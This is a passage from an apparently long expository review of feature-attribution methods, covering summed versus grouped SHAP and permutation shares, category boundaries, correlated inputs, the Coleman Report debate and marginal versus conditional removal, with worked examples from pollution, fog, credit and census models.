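Taking absolute values before adding features together can never make a category look smaller, because |*a* + *b*| is at most |*a*| + |*b*|. A category with a single feature is unaffected. Published feature averages can therefore limit the possible size of a category's net movement, which is what remains after its features partly cancel. In the subtropical pollution model of Utsho and colleagues, latitude averaged 8.22 and longitude 4.46, so geography's net movement is between 3.76 and 12.68. The four weather features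 total 5.53, so weather's net movement is at most 5.53. Geography probably still leads, since latitude and longitude would have to oppose each other almost all the time for geography to fall behind, but the averages alone don't prove it.

### How the number of features inflates a share

Cancellation favors categories with many features. Suppose categories A and B move the output equally, each making a Gaussian contribution with standard deviation σ. B has one feature, while A has *n* independent features of equal size, so the contribution of each feature in A has standard deviation σ/√*n*.

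The average absolute value of a Gaussian quantity centred on zero is its standard deviation times √(2/π). The recipe therefore credits the categories with

$$M_A=n\cdot\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt n}\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}=\sqrt n\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}},\qquad M_B=\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}$$

and A's summed share is

$$\frac{M_A}{M_A+M_B}=\frac{\sqrt n}{\sqrt n+1}$$

That is 67% for 4 features, 83% for 25 and 91% for 100. If the analyst adds A's contributions before taking absolute values, its share is 50% for every *n*. The model has no interactions and the features are independent, so the theorem of Jullum and colleagues applies. The signed category scores are therefore identical under both methods, and the difference comes only from the absolute values. Models that use both video and text are an extreme case, because their categories can differ enormously in size.

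Positive correlation among A's contributions reduces the inflation. If every pair has a correlation of *r*, the factor √*n* becomes √(*n*/(1+(*n*−1)*r*)). With 100 features, A's share falls from 91% to 75% at a correlation of 0.1 and to 58% at 0.5. At a correlation of 1, nothing cancels and the share is 50%. Contributions can still cancel when the inputs are correlated, because a model can respond to two correlated inputs in opposite directions.

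Contributions that offset one another inflate a sum even more. Au and colleagues give an example with permutation importance in which two four-valued features influence the outcome equally. The researchers kept one as it was and replaced the other with three yes-or-no features, as software often requires. The intact feature scored 2.63. The three replacements scored 2.45, 1.00 and 1.71 when shuffled separately, which add up to 5.16 and would give them a 66% share. When shuffled together, they scored 2.65, which gives them a share close to the correct 50%. The three are linked because at most one of them can be "yes" for any data point.

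Dividing each category's score by its number of features, as some researchers have proposed, penalises a category for containing useless features. Au and colleagues show this in a simulation where one category had six features, two of which affected the outcome, and another had two features, one of which did. All three active features had equal effects. The grouped Shapley scores were about 1.1 and 0.55, matching the two-to-one ratio of active features. Dividing by the number of features changed them to about 0.18 and 0.27, which put the smaller category first. Grouped scoring needs no correction for size, because a feature that never affects the model adds nothing to its category's score.

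Even when features are scored as a group, however, the scores measure how much the model relies on each category, which can differ from the category's influence on the outcome. In another simulation by Au and colleagues, three categories of ten features had equal influence on the outcome, but the features were more strongly correlated in some categories than in others. A random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) relied much more on the category whose features were highly correlated. When the researchers shuffled whole categories to measure permutation importance, the least correlated category scored, on average, less than half as much as the highly correlated one.

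### Two published ways of adding up

A sum of absolute scores can be hard to interpret, as a study of atmospheric molecules shows. In *An interpretable molecular descriptor for machine learning predictions in atmospheric science*, Lind, Sandström and Rinke (2025) predicted properties such as the energy needed to evaporate a compound. Their inputs combined MACCS, a general-purpose set of 166 structural features, with features chosen for atmospheric chemistry. They took the ten features with the largest absolute SHAP values and added those values within four categories: MACCS features other than oxygen counts, functional groups (small clusters of atoms that shape a molecule's behaviour), the number of carbon atoms and the number of oxygen atoms.

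The MACCS category had more than half of the total for every property. For the energy of evaporation, however, a model with only MACCS features had an average error of about 10 kilojoules per mole, compared with 5.0 for a model with only the atmospheric features and 2.4 for the combined model. Lind and colleagues note the contrast between the category's large share and its weaker predictions.

The number of features may explain part of it, because the MACCS category could draw on well over a hundred features while the carbon category has one. But keeping only the top ten features works in the opposite direction, because it discards the small scores that add up in a large category. The denominator of the percentages is also unclear. The text describes grouping the top ten features, while the chart's caption gives each category as a proportion of the importance of all features.

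Bosschieter, França and colleagues (2025), in *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models Might Be Groups*, add first and take absolute values afterwards. Generalized additive models give each feature its own curve, $f_i$, and add up the values read from the curves, sometimes with extra terms for pairs of features. The importance of a group *G* over *m* cases is

$$I_G=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\Bigl|\sum_{i\in G}f_i\bigl(x_i^{(k)}\bigr)\Bigr|$$

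The paper calls the alternative, summing the features' absolute scores, "flawed" because having more features artificially inflates the sum. Adding pure noise to a group leaves $I_G$ almost unchanged. An analyst can also define the groups after training and let them overlap.

Bosschieter and colleagues suggest dividing each group's importance by the importance of all features taken together. The resulting percentages need not add up to 100%, so they are not category shares. In the pollution example, all the features together move both forecasts by 2 units, weather moves them by 1 on average, and emissions by 2. Weather would therefore have 50% of the total importance and emissions 100%. To get shares, the analyst has to divide each category's score by the sum of the category scores, which is 3.

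Their experiments on artificial data show how much the effects of two features can cancel when the features are scored as a pair. When the second feature was an exact copy of the first, the pair's importance was the sum of the two separate scores. When two independent features pushed the prediction in opposite directions, the pair scored slightly more than either feature alone but far less than their sum. When the opposing features were also strongly correlated, the pair scored less than either one, and its importance approached zero as the correlation approached 1.

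This last result shows a weakness of adding first. The outcome in that experiment depended entirely on which of the two features was larger, so their category contained all the relevant information, yet it was scored as having almost no importance. The paper gives age and medication as a realistic example. Older patients have a higher risk, but they also take more medication, which lowers it. A small category score could mean that the model ignores both features, or that it relies on both and their effects usually cancel out. The separate feature scores distinguish these possibilities.

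In real data, scoring features as a group can also reveal an important category whose features look minor individually. Bosschieter and colleagues predicted a symptom of depression in adolescents from 154 features in nine groups, using 1,396 visits by 521 participants. Five of the groups were more important than the most important single feature, emotional stability. The top group, life events and trauma, contained many highly correlated features with low individual scores. A model trained on only the top three groups was nearly as accurate as one trained on all nine, so a group can score as important without being needed for accurate predictions.

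### A fog forecast with opposite rankings

Krell and colleagues tested the effect of grouping on FogNet, a neural network that forecasts coastal fog at an airport in Port Aransas, Texas, 24 hours ahead. Its input is a stack of 384 maps, each a grid of 32 by 32 cells. Most come from a numerical weather forecast and show one quantity at one height and time. The maps belong to five physical groups. (The paper's group sizes add up to 392, eight more than its total.)

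| Group | Main contents | Maps |
|---|---|---|
| Wind | Wind at different heights | 108 |
| Turbulence | Turbulence and specific humidity | 96 |
| Temperature profile | Temperature and relative humidity at different heights | 108 |
| Surface moisture | Surface moisture, saturation, visibility and vertical air movement | 68 |
| Sea surface | Sea temperature and its difference from air temperature and dew point | 12 |

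The researchers measured permutation importance for small patches within each map, for single maps, and for whole groups. They then added the scores of the patches and maps within each group. They also used loss-based Shapley values and refitting without the group, but only for whole groups, because both methods required too much computation at the finer levels. Refitting for every grid cell of every map would have taken more than 786,000 hours.

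Surface moisture ranked first by summed patch scores and by summed map scores, but last when whole groups were shuffled. The temperature profile had practically no importance in the summed patch scores, but shuffling the whole group considerably reduced the model's skill.

The number of features can't explain this, since the temperature profile has more maps than surface moisture. A plausible reason is that the temperature at one height is a weak indicator of fog, but a rise in temperature with height, called an inversion, is critical to its formation. Shuffling one patch leaves most of that pattern intact, while shuffling the whole group destroys it.

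Redundancy can have the same effect. Suppose a model predicts perfectly by averaging *n* identical copies of a reading with variance σ². Shuffling one copy causes an average squared error of 2σ²/*n*², so the separate scores sum to 2σ²/*n*. Shuffling all the copies together causes an error of 2σ². With 100 copies, the sum is one hundredth of the group's score. Permutation scores lack the efficiency property of Shapley values, so they need not add up to the effect of shuffling everything. Their sum can be far below the group's score, as here, or far above it, as with the three yes-or-no features.

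Krell and colleagues reply that the rankings do not contradict each other, because they measure different things. Patch scores measure how much the forecasts depend on isolated patches, and group scores measure how much they depend on everything in the group. They recommend scoring at several levels and learning from the disagreement. They take importance that vanishes at finer levels as a sign that the model has learned large-scale patterns in wind, turbulence and temperature. Surface moisture and sea-surface data keep their importance at every level, which suggests smaller, more local patterns.

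They are right that the scores measure different things, but the scores are not equally useful for a claim about categories. A reader who learns that surface moisture is the dominant category will take this to be about the category as a whole, and only the tests on whole groups measure that. A sum of patch scores adds up the results of thousands of separate experiments, each with nearly all of the group intact, so it does not predict what would happen if the group were missing. Krell and colleagues point out that someone relying on the patch scores might redesign FogNet without the temperature profile and lose much of its skill.

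The inference about large-scale patterns is less certain. In the example of the identical copies, importance also shrinks at finer levels, even though the model has learned no pattern. Neighbouring weather maps are highly correlated, so redundancy could explain some of the researchers' results. The patch scores were also unstable. Each complete run took 80 hours, and the maps of important patches from three runs had little in common, although the rankings of the summed scores were fairly consistent.

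The three methods ranked the groups differently even when they scored each group as a whole. Krell and colleagues expected this of refitting, because a retrained model can learn to use other data instead, and refitting did give the groups fairly similar scores. They were more concerned that permutation importance and loss-based Shapley values disagreed, since both describe the same trained model. Ordinary SHAP values for whole groups gave yet another ranking. When FogNet predicted fog, surface moisture pushed it towards that prediction more strongly than any other group did, although surface moisture had ranked last in one test of accuracy that used the same categories.

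## How far does the result depend on where the category lines are drawn?

The category lines alone can decide which category is dominant, even when the model and every attribution stay the same. Suppose a fog model has five features with these average absolute attributions:

| Feature | Average absolute attribution |
|---|---|
| Wind | 2.5 |
| Air temperature | 1.5 |
| Humidity | 2.0 |
| Soil wetness | 2.5 |
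| Dew | 1.5 |

Wind and air temperature are clearly weather, while soil wetness and dew are surface moisture. Humidity could go in either category, and whichever one the analyst chooses leads by 60% to 40%.

Moving a feature to another category moves its share too, so the gap between the two categories changes by twice that share. A lead is therefore safe only if it is more than twice the share of any feature that could reasonably go in another category. Here humidity's share is 20%, so the lead would have to be over 40 points, but it is only 20. Real categories have the same problem. In the coastal fog model, specific humidity was grouped with turbulence and relative humidity with temperature, although there was a separate group for surface moisture.

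This arithmetic works only for summed shares. With grouped shares, moving humidity to another category changes which features enter the calculation together, so the analyst has to recompute the shares.

### Merging and splitting

Splitting the largest category can also make a different category the largest. Suppose humidity counts as weather, so weather has 60% and surface moisture has 40%. If someone then divides weather into wind (25%) and air conditions (35%) for more detail, surface moisture becomes the largest category, although its share hasn't changed.

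Even ten features can be sorted into categories in 115,975 ways. If one feature has more than half of the total, the category containing it comes first however the features are sorted. Otherwise, an analyst could put the largest feature in one category and all the others in a second, which would have at least as large a share.

With grouped shares, merging or splitting categories changes the credit itself. Suppose a bank approves any application that includes either a guarantor's signature or both a payslip and a tax return. As separate categories, the signature gets 67% and the two income documents get 17% each. If the analyst merges the income documents, each of the two remaining categories is enough for approval, so each gets 50%, and the income documents' combined share rises from a third to a half. In the earlier loan example, where the bank required every document, merging two income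 categories would lower their combined share instead.

*Mechanism Design in Max-Flows* (2025) gives similar results for a game in which each player owns a link in a network and a set of links is worth the largest flow it can carry. Splitting one link in two raised its owner's total Shapley value from 1/30 to 2/42, while merging two parallel links raised their total from 2/6 to 1/2. So no simple correction for the number of categories could work in every case.

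*Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026), a paper on explaining changes in banks' loss forecasts, warns that putting unlike inputs into one category can hide important interactions between them. But very fine categories can require more model runs than a bank can practically carry out.

### A feature that belongs to two categories

Han's model of US broadband adoption has 65 features in ten categories. One category contains 14 interaction features, which Han made by combining other features. The highest-ranked feature in the model is one of these, the product of log median income and the percentage of people with a bachelor's degree. Its average absolute SHAP value is 0.0230.

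One feature is about income and education equally, so its label affects the category shares. Among the 15 highest-ranked features, the four ordinary income features total 0.0296 and the two ordinary education features total 0.0178.

| Where the product goes | Income | Education |
|---|---|---|
| In a separate category | 0.0296 | 0.0178 |
| With income | 0.0526 | 0.0178 |
| With education | 0.0296 | 0.0408 |
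| Half to each | 0.0411 | 0.0293 |

Only two income features and two education features are missing from the top 15. Each scores at most 0.0026, so including them would add at most 0.0052 to either total, which is too little to change the order in any row.

Under Han's ten categories, the interaction features might come first. The two interaction features in the top 15 total 0.0286, and if the other twelve average at least about 0.0005 each, the category is certain to rank ahead of income. But a policymaker would learn very little from being told that interaction features are dominant.

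Han instead treats income and education as one dominant group, which has the largest share however the product is classified. This makes the conclusion safer, but it no longer shows which of the two matters more, and someone choosing between subsidies and digital-skills training would probably want to know that.

Han then removed all 14 interaction features and retrained the model. The new model explained 53.4% of the variation in the adoption gap, almost the same as the 53.3% before. Han gives two feature scores for the new model. The score of log median income rose from 0.0182 to 0.030, while the score of the percentage without a high-school diploma fell from 0.0110 to 0.010.

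Pairs of income and education features were still the strongest interactions in the retrained model, which had learned to combine them without being given their product. Han concludes that the product ranked first because the original model concentrated the joint effect in that one feature, and that its rank does not mean it contained information that the income and education features lacked.

### Changing how a feature is recorded

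Analysts often change features in less noticeable ways, such as grouping exact ages into ranges, or bins. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, tested the effect on two sets of 2018 census data from Virginia. One had 46,144 people and eight features for predicting whether a person earned more than $50,000. The other had 25,524 people and 16 features for predicting whether a person had public health insurance. The researchers binned age, merged racial categories and computed SHAP values for gradient-boosted tree models.

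Binning can reduce how much of a score is attributed to age because it hides how unusual a person's age is. Suppose a loan score rises by 1 point per year of age and the average age is 45. A 25-year-old gets −20 for age. If an analyst puts everyone under 50 in one bin and treats them all as 38, and the average stays at 45, the same person gets −7.

In one case from the income data, age had a SHAP value of 0.99 and ranked first. After the researchers sorted ages into 12 bins of equal width, its value fell to 0.37 and it ranked fifth, although the model was the same. Across the income data, retraining the model with binned ages moved age by as much as 20 places in some people's rankings. The rankings had more than eight places because each possible answer to a question such as occupation counted as a separate feature. When age had been the most important feature, it often fell by three to five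 places.

The retrained models have less information about age, so a lower score may describe them correctly. Hwang and colleagues got stronger evidence from a second set of experiments, in which they kept the model fixed and changed only the data they gave to SHAP. They showed that a company could choose bins that make age look unimportant while its model still uses exact ages. Merging White and Black people into one category likewise brought the importance of race close to zero in the insurance data.

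Hwang and colleagues checked whether the attributions still added up to the model's original decision for each person. The attributions did so in 88.6% to 97.4% of cases for age, depending on the dataset and the number of bins, and in at least 98% of cases for race. The researchers describe the effect on predictions as minimal, which is fair for race but understates the effect for age at the low end, where more than one explanation in ten added up to a different decision from the model's.

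An auditor who receives only the prepared data would struggle to notice the change. Hwang and colleagues therefore recommend that audits also cover data preparation. Their experiments concern single features, but a summed share for a "demographics" category would usually shrink along with the scores for age and race.

### Categories based on meaning

Attribution methods give little help with choosing categories. They take the categories as given, as Zheng, Deng and Zhang point out in *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition*. Most analysts group features by meaning, which has the great advantage that readers understand names such as "weather" and can compare them between studies.

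But when features are grouped by meaning, it is usually unclear where some of them belong. *Data-Driven Discovery of Feature Groups in Clinical Time Series* (2025) describes patient records with hundreds of different measurements, which even medical experts find hard to group from their knowledge alone.

Several sets of categories can also be equally meaningful. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, asked a language model to sort another language model's internal components into named groups. They used 15 examples that people had already sorted. People made an average of 6.6 groups per example. The language model made 8.3, or 11.1 without a final step that merged similar groups and dropped irrelevant ones.

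The researchers checked whether the groups made sense by testing whether a language model could use a group's description to recognise texts that activated its members. The model was right 83.2% of the time with the final step, 82.1% without it and 81.8% for the human groups. The test could confirm that a set of groups was meaningful, but it gave little basis for choosing between 8 groups and 11. The language model's groups also failed on arithmetic problems, where the labels were too coarse to show the known structure of the calculation.

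### Categories based on credit rules

Lenders have another reason to choose categories carefully, because bank regulators expect models to make sense in terms of lending practice. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator, called this "conceptual soundness" in a 2021 handbook. In *Why Groups Matter*, Chen, Chen and Ye (2024) used this idea to decide which features belong together. They derived their rules from credit practice because the regulator did not supply a list of categories.

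One rule is to put features in the same category if a lender could have recorded the same facts using different features. Suppose one lender records how many payments were less than three months late and how many were more. Another records the total number of late payments and the number more than three months late. Both have the same information, so their models can make identical predictions.

In the paper's example, the third feature is income, and a high enough value for either income or late payments raises the output from almost 0 to almost 1. (The formula is only an illustration, since high income would not normally raise the risk of default.) The borrower has 40 payments more than three months late and no other late payments. The summed share of late payments is 1/2 with the first lender's features but 2/3 with the second lender's, because the same 40 payments appear in two of the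 second lender's features and either one can raise the output alone. The grouped share is 1/2 for both lenders, since all the information about late payments enters together.

Ratios should likewise be in the same category as the quantities used to calculate them. In a bankruptcy model with total assets, retained earnings and sales, Chen, Chen and Ye replaced retained earnings with the ratio of retained earnings to assets. The predictions stayed the same, but the summed share of assets and earnings fell from 66% to 50%. The baseline sets assets to zero, so the ratio has no effect until assets enter. When assets and earnings are treated as one group, their share is 50% in both versions.

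Features also belong together if an increase in any of them should raise the credit for the whole category. In another example, the features are the number of late payments, the amount owed on them and a credit score. Raising the number of late payments from 2 to 4 lowered the summed credit for late payments from 1.33 to 1.16, even though the borrower's payment record had become more of a concern. The grouped credit stayed at 1.00. In real credit data, the summed credit for late payments also fell when a payment went from 30 to 60 days late, but the credit according to Owen values did not.

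These rules produce categories that a loan officer would recognise, and grouped shares that don't depend on how features are organised within a category. They help less when a feature fits more than one category. For example, Chen, Chen and Ye's "income information" category includes the ratio of monthly debt payments and living costs to income, which is arguably as much about debt as about income.

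Applying the ratio rule to Han's products would put income and education in the same category. Han's other interaction features include rural × poverty, rural × elderly and elderly × renter. Keeping each of these with the variables it combines would also bring in the categories for rurality, age and housing, so five of the nine ordinary categories would merge into one that would be hard to name usefully.

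### Categories based on measured dependence

An analyst can instead measure which features vary together and group those. This requires less judgement about meaning and tends to bring summed and grouped shares closer together. *GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026) uses such groups for data recorded over time, and its attributions changed little when the researchers switched between ten sets of baseline data.

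But the categories then depend on the dataset. In a town where traffic is heaviest on still winter mornings, traffic and wind might fall in the same category. Summer data could put them in separate categories, even if the model had not changed.

### Categories based on interaction

Categories can also be drawn to group features that interact in the model. In the earlier pollution forecast, wind alone added 1 unit, emissions alone added nothing, and the two together added 3. A method that counts only wind's separate effect gives it 1. A method that removes wind from the full set of features gives it 3, and its Shapley value is 2. For emissions, the three results are 0, 2 and 1. If wind and emissions form one category, all three methods give that category 3 and humidity −1.

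Laberge and Ahmad (2026), in *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Adaptive Feature Grouping*, proved a general version of this result. Interactions between categories cause explanation methods to disagree. Without them, one explanation is best by all the usual measures of how well explanations match a model. Their algorithm starts with single features, or small patches of an image, and repeatedly merges groups that interact strongly, which brings the methods' results closer together.

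The obvious danger is that one category containing everything would produce perfect agreement. Xu, Cüppers and Vreeken (2024), in *Succinct Interaction-Aware Explanations*, prevent this with a penalty on large categories. For each prediction *f*(*x*), measured from a baseline of zero, they look for the set of categories Π that minimises

$$\Bigl(f(x)-\sum_{S\in\Pi}v(S)\Bigr)^2+\lambda\sum_{S\in\Pi}\frac{|S|(|S|-1)}{2}$$

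The first term is the squared error from adding up the categories' separate effects. The second is the number of pairs of features that share a category, multiplied by a penalty λ that the analyst chooses. In the pollution example, the forecast is 2 units above the baseline. If each of the three features is its own category, their separate effects are 1, 0 and −1. These add up to 0 instead of 2, so the squared error is 4. Putting wind and emissions in one category removes the error but adds one pair, so the method joins them if λ is less than 4.

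Xu and colleagues applied the method to a prediction of high demand for rental bikes. Ordinary SHAP values gave winter and humidity positive credit and the medium temperature negative credit, which is hard to interpret. The new method put season, humidity and temperature in one category and weekday and wind speed in another. The explanation was then that the day was dry and warm for winter, and that it was a Saturday with little wind.

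That explains one prediction well, but it can't show how much weather matters compared with the calendar, because both categories mix the two. In the pollution example, merging wind and emissions likewise makes it impossible to tell whether weather or emissions had more effect. Xu and colleagues' method also chooses new categories for each prediction, so there may be no fixed set of categories whose shares could be averaged over many cases.

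*Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) puts two features in the same category whenever a chain of interactions connects them, even if they do not interact directly. In a model with many interactions, one category could therefore contain most of the features. In their slides, Laberge and Ahmad ask, "How do we interpret the contribution of a group???"

*GRANITE* (2026) instead proposes dividing the cases into regions where explanation methods agree. The weather and emissions categories could then keep their names, but readers would get a separate set of percentages for each region instead of one for the whole model. Removing interactions does not guarantee agreement. In one of *GRANITE*'s examples, a feature with no interactions still gets different amounts of credit from different methods because the features depend on one another.

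## What happens to the shares when categories are correlated?

When two categories vary together, they contain some of the same information about the outcome. Shares that add up to 100% must include this common information, and the usual methods assign it to the categories differently.

Take a town where pollution *y* rises with still air (*x*₁) and with emissions from heating (*x*₂), and where cold days tend to bring both. The two features are standardised, so each has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Their correlation ρ is 0.8, and *y* = *x*₁ + *x*₂. The variance of *y* is

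$$\operatorname{Var}(y)=1+1+2\rho=3.6$$

Knowing *x*₁ also allows a good guess at *x*₂, whose expected value is then 0.8*x*₁. The best forecast from *x*₁ alone is therefore 1.8*x*₁, which has a variance of 1.8² = 3.24. So if *x*₁ enters the calculation first, it explains 3.24/3.6 = 90% of the variance and leaves 10% for *x*₂. The shares are reversed if *x*₂ enters first. For any correlation ρ, the feature that enters first gets (1 + ρ)/2 and the other gets (1 − ρ)/2.

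Both figures for *x*₁ are correct, because *x*₁ predicts pollution very well alone but adds little once *x*₂ is known. The formula for *y* treats the two features identically, so an analyst who reports only one order decides which category appears dominant by choosing that order.

### The Coleman Report

This became a public issue in the United States in the 1960s. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 required a survey of unequal opportunities in education. The sociologist James Coleman and six colleagues published the results in 1966 as *Equality of Educational Opportunity*, usually called the Coleman Report. Among other things, it examined how pupils' test scores were related to their schools and family backgrounds.

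According to The Harvard Crimson's *Coleman Report Brings Revolution, No Solution* (1967), school facilities were the least influential of the four factors that Coleman had linked to low achievement. Gamoran and Long (2006) write, in a working paper also called *Equality of Educational Opportunity*, that the Coleman report's most cited contribution is probably the debate it started over school resources and family background.

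The economists Bowles and Levin (1968), in *The Determinants of Scholastic Achievement*, argued that the data did not support many of the findings. They criticised the measurement of school resources and the controls for social background, and objected that the statistical techniques were inappropriate for variables that depended on one another. If children from richer families tend to go to better-equipped schools, a calculation that credits schools only with what family background cannot explain will give schools a small share even if they matter a great deal.

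Cain and Watts (1968), in *Problems in Making Policy Inferences from the Coleman Report*, worked out what the report's measure of "strength" meant. It was the percentage of variance that a variable uniquely explains, which is the figure for entering last. In slightly different notation, their formula is

$$U_i=b_i^2\,\frac{s_i^2}{s_y^2}\,(1-R_i^2)$$

Here *b*ᵢ is the change in the outcome for a one-unit change in the variable, *s*ᵢ and *s*ᵧ are the standard deviations of the variable and the outcome, and *R*ᵢ² is the fraction of the variable's variance that the other variables explain. In the pollution example, *b*ᵢ and *s*ᵢ are 1, *s*ᵧ² is 3.6 and *R*ᵢ² is 0.8² = 0.64, so *U*ᵢ is 0.36/3.6, or 10%.

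Coleman's reply to Bowles and Levin also used a "unique contribution" that discounted each variable for its overlap with the others. Cain and Watts point out that his definition was correct only for a variable with a variance of 1.

Their main objection was that even a correct figure would not help anyone choose a policy. A government deciding between smaller classes and better laboratories needs to know how much scores would rise if it spent the same sum on each. That depends on *b*ᵢ and on costs, whereas *U*ᵢ depends partly on how the variables vary together. In the pollution example, raising *x*₁ by one unit always raises *y* by one unit, but the unique share of *x*₁ is 50% at a correlation of 0, 10% at 0.8 and 2.5% at 0.95.

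A variable's share also depends on how much the variable differs from case to case. If every school had the same library, libraries would explain none of the differences between pupils, even if all pupils would learn less without one. The Harvard Crimson also reported Coleman's finding that school facilities were substantially the same. If so, facilities would explain little variance, whatever their effect on learning.

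Cain and Watts suspected that the measure came from confusing statistical significance with practical importance, since *U*ᵢ is proportional to the number statisticians use to test whether a variable has any effect. They recommended reporting *b*ᵢ in units that make policies comparable, such as the change in scores per dollar.

In *Towards an Educational Production Function*, Bowles (1970) set out to estimate how much each school and family input adds to achievement. He warned that survey data are of very limited use for predicting what would happen if schools changed, so a coefficient answers that policy question better only if the model behind it is sound.

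### Unique and shared parts

An analyst can avoid choosing an order by reporting the overlap separately. Let *R*²(A) and *R*²(B) be the fractions of variance that categories A and B explain alone, and *R*²(AB) the fraction they explain together. The split has three parts:

$$U_A=R^2(AB)-R^2(B)$$
$$U_B=R^2(AB)-R^2(A)$$
$$C=R^2(A)+R^2(B)-R^2(AB)$$

In the pollution example, still air and emissions each have a unique part of 10%, and the shared part *C* is 80%. This method is called commonality analysis. Alexander Mood, one of Coleman's co-authors, helped develop it in the years after the dispute.

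The three numbers are more informative than a pair of shares because they show how much of the result depends on the order chosen. They are also harder to read. Three categories have seven parts, because each pair can overlap and so can all three, and five categories have 31.

The shared part can also be negative. If the correlation in the pollution example were −0.5, each feature would explain only 25% alone, because a rise in one would usually come with a fall in the other. Together they would still explain 100%, so each would have a unique part of 75% and the shared part would be −50%, which a pie chart cannot show.

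### Variance shares that still add up

Shapley effects, which apply Shapley's formula to variance, average over the orders instead. With two categories, each gets its unique part plus half of the shared part. In the original example, that is 10% + 40% = 50% each.

The Sobol indices do much worse. The group indices, which measure what each feature explains alone, are 90% each and add up to 180%. The total indices, which measure what each feature adds when the other is known, are 10% each and add up to 20%. With independent categories, a total index is never smaller than the corresponding group index.

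*High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) explains that Sobol indices rely on splitting a model into separate effects and interactions, which can be done in more than one way when inputs are dependent. The indices can still be calculated, but they are no longer percentages of variance. Shapley effects remain positive and add up to the whole, so they are convenient to read as percentages. *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (2025) also describes them as still meaningful for correlated inputs, because they distribute the common effects equitably.

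But Shapley effects combine the contributions of interactions and statistical dependence instead of separating them, as Hirono and Goda (2026) note in *Coupled unbiased MCMC for estimating Shapley effects under dependent inputs*. Suppose a second town's pollution is *x*₁ × *x*₂, where the two features are independent and have mean zero. Neither feature explains any variance alone, and together they explain all of it, so each has a Shapley effect of 50%. The first town has the same shares, although either of its features alone explains 90% of the variance. Measuring only one feature to save money would therefore work in the first town but not in the second.

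### Credit for a feature the model never reads

So far, the outcome has depended on both features. Now suppose a model outputs *x*₁ and ignores *x*₂, which is also in the dataset. The two features are Gaussian with a correlation of 0.9. Whether *x*₂ gets any credit depends on how the analyst represents an absent feature.

Marginal removal draws stand-in values for the absent features without regard to the known ones. Conditional removal draws values that are consistent with the known ones. If the known features are *S* and the rest are −*S*, the expected predictions are

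$$v_{\text{marg}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{-S})\bigr]\qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr]$$

To divide up variance, the analyst takes the variance of these expected predictions over all cases. The results differ in only one row:

| Known features | Marginal removal | Conditional removal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| *x*₁ | 1 | 1 |
| *x*₂ | 0 | 0.81 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

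If only *x*₂ is known, marginal removal fills in *x*₁ at random, so the expected output is 0 whatever the value of *x*₂. With conditional removal, the expected output is 0.9*x*₂, which has variance 0.9² = 0.81.

There are two orders in which the features can enter. Under conditional removal, *x*₂ adds 0.81 when it comes first and 1 − 1 = 0 when it comes second, so its Shapley value is

$$\phi_2=\frac{\rho^2+0}{2}=\frac{0.81}{2}=0.405$$

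The other feature adds 1 when it comes first and 0.19 when it comes second, which averages to 0.595. The unused feature therefore has a share of about 40%. Under marginal removal it adds nothing in either order, so its share is 0%.

The usual five-step recipe gives almost the same result. Conditional removal assigns 0.45*x*₂ to *x*₂ and the rest of the prediction to *x*₁. The standard deviations of these attributions are 0.45 for *x*₂ and 0.63 for *x*₁, so *x*₂ gets a share of 42%.

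A category the model doesn't use can even receive most of the credit. If category B contained nine exact copies of *x*₁ and the model used none of them, conditional removal would give each of the ten features a tenth of the credit. B's summed share would then be 90%, and its grouped share 50%.

### Which kind of removal is right?

Marginal removal describes the model's formula. A feature the formula does not use, such as *x*₂, gets no credit, however strongly it is correlated with others. An applicant who has been refused a loan needs this kind of explanation, because US rules on credit refusals require the lender to give reasons it actually considered or scored.

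Drawing features independently, however, means the model has to make predictions for unrealistic inputs. With a correlation of 0.9, fewer than one real case in 100,000 has *x*₁ above 1 and *x*₂ below −1. Independent draws produce such a case about one time in 40. The model has almost no training data for these cases, yet its outputs for them still affect the attributions. The earlier example of wind and frost showed how outputs for impossible weather could cancel a real effect. Permutation importance has the same weakness. Au and colleagues warn that it often fails when features are dependent because it relies on regions with few or no observations.

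Jullum and colleagues prefer conditional removal because it keeps to realistic inputs. It also suits some questions about proxies. Suppose a bank's model reads a person's postcode but not their ethnicity, and the two are correlated. Marginal removal gives ethnicity 0%, which is correct in that the formula doesn't use ethnicity, but would mislead someone investigating whether approvals differ between ethnic groups. Conditional removal gives ethnicity some credit, because knowing it helps to predict the model's output.

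In practice, nobody knows the true distribution of the features, and Jullum and colleagues say that poor estimates of it can lead to severely inaccurate Shapley values. They add that the fast SHAP algorithm for tree models, which uses the dependence the trees have learned, can also be highly inaccurate.

Not all conditional methods give credit to unused features. Conditional permutation importance shuffles a feature only among cases in which the other features have similar values. For the model that reads only *x*₁, ordinary shuffling of *x*₁ produces an average squared change in output of 2. Shuffling it among cases with the same *x*₂ produces only 2(1 − 0.81) = 0.38. The unused feature scores zero either way, but the score of *x*₁, which determines the whole output, falls by about four fifths. Au and colleagues left conditional versions out of their comparison because those scores measure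 something different, which is what a feature adds when the others are already known.

*Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations* (Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues, 2021) treats the choice between conditional and marginal removal as a matter of purpose. It relays the suggestion that conditional removal suits scientific work that aims to understand the data, and marginal removal suits explaining the model itself. That is sensible, but many published category shares are ambiguous about their purpose. A title such as "weather dominates emissions" sounds like a claim about the data, even when the software used marginal removal.

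### Models that agree on the data but not on the shares

Miroshnikov and colleagues at the lender Discover Financial Services asked how much an explanation can change when a model changes only slightly. Banks retrain their models regularly, and a new version with nearly identical predictions should arguably have nearly identical explanations.

With conditional removal, two models' Shapley values provably differ by no more than the root-mean-square difference between their predictions on real data, even taking all features together.

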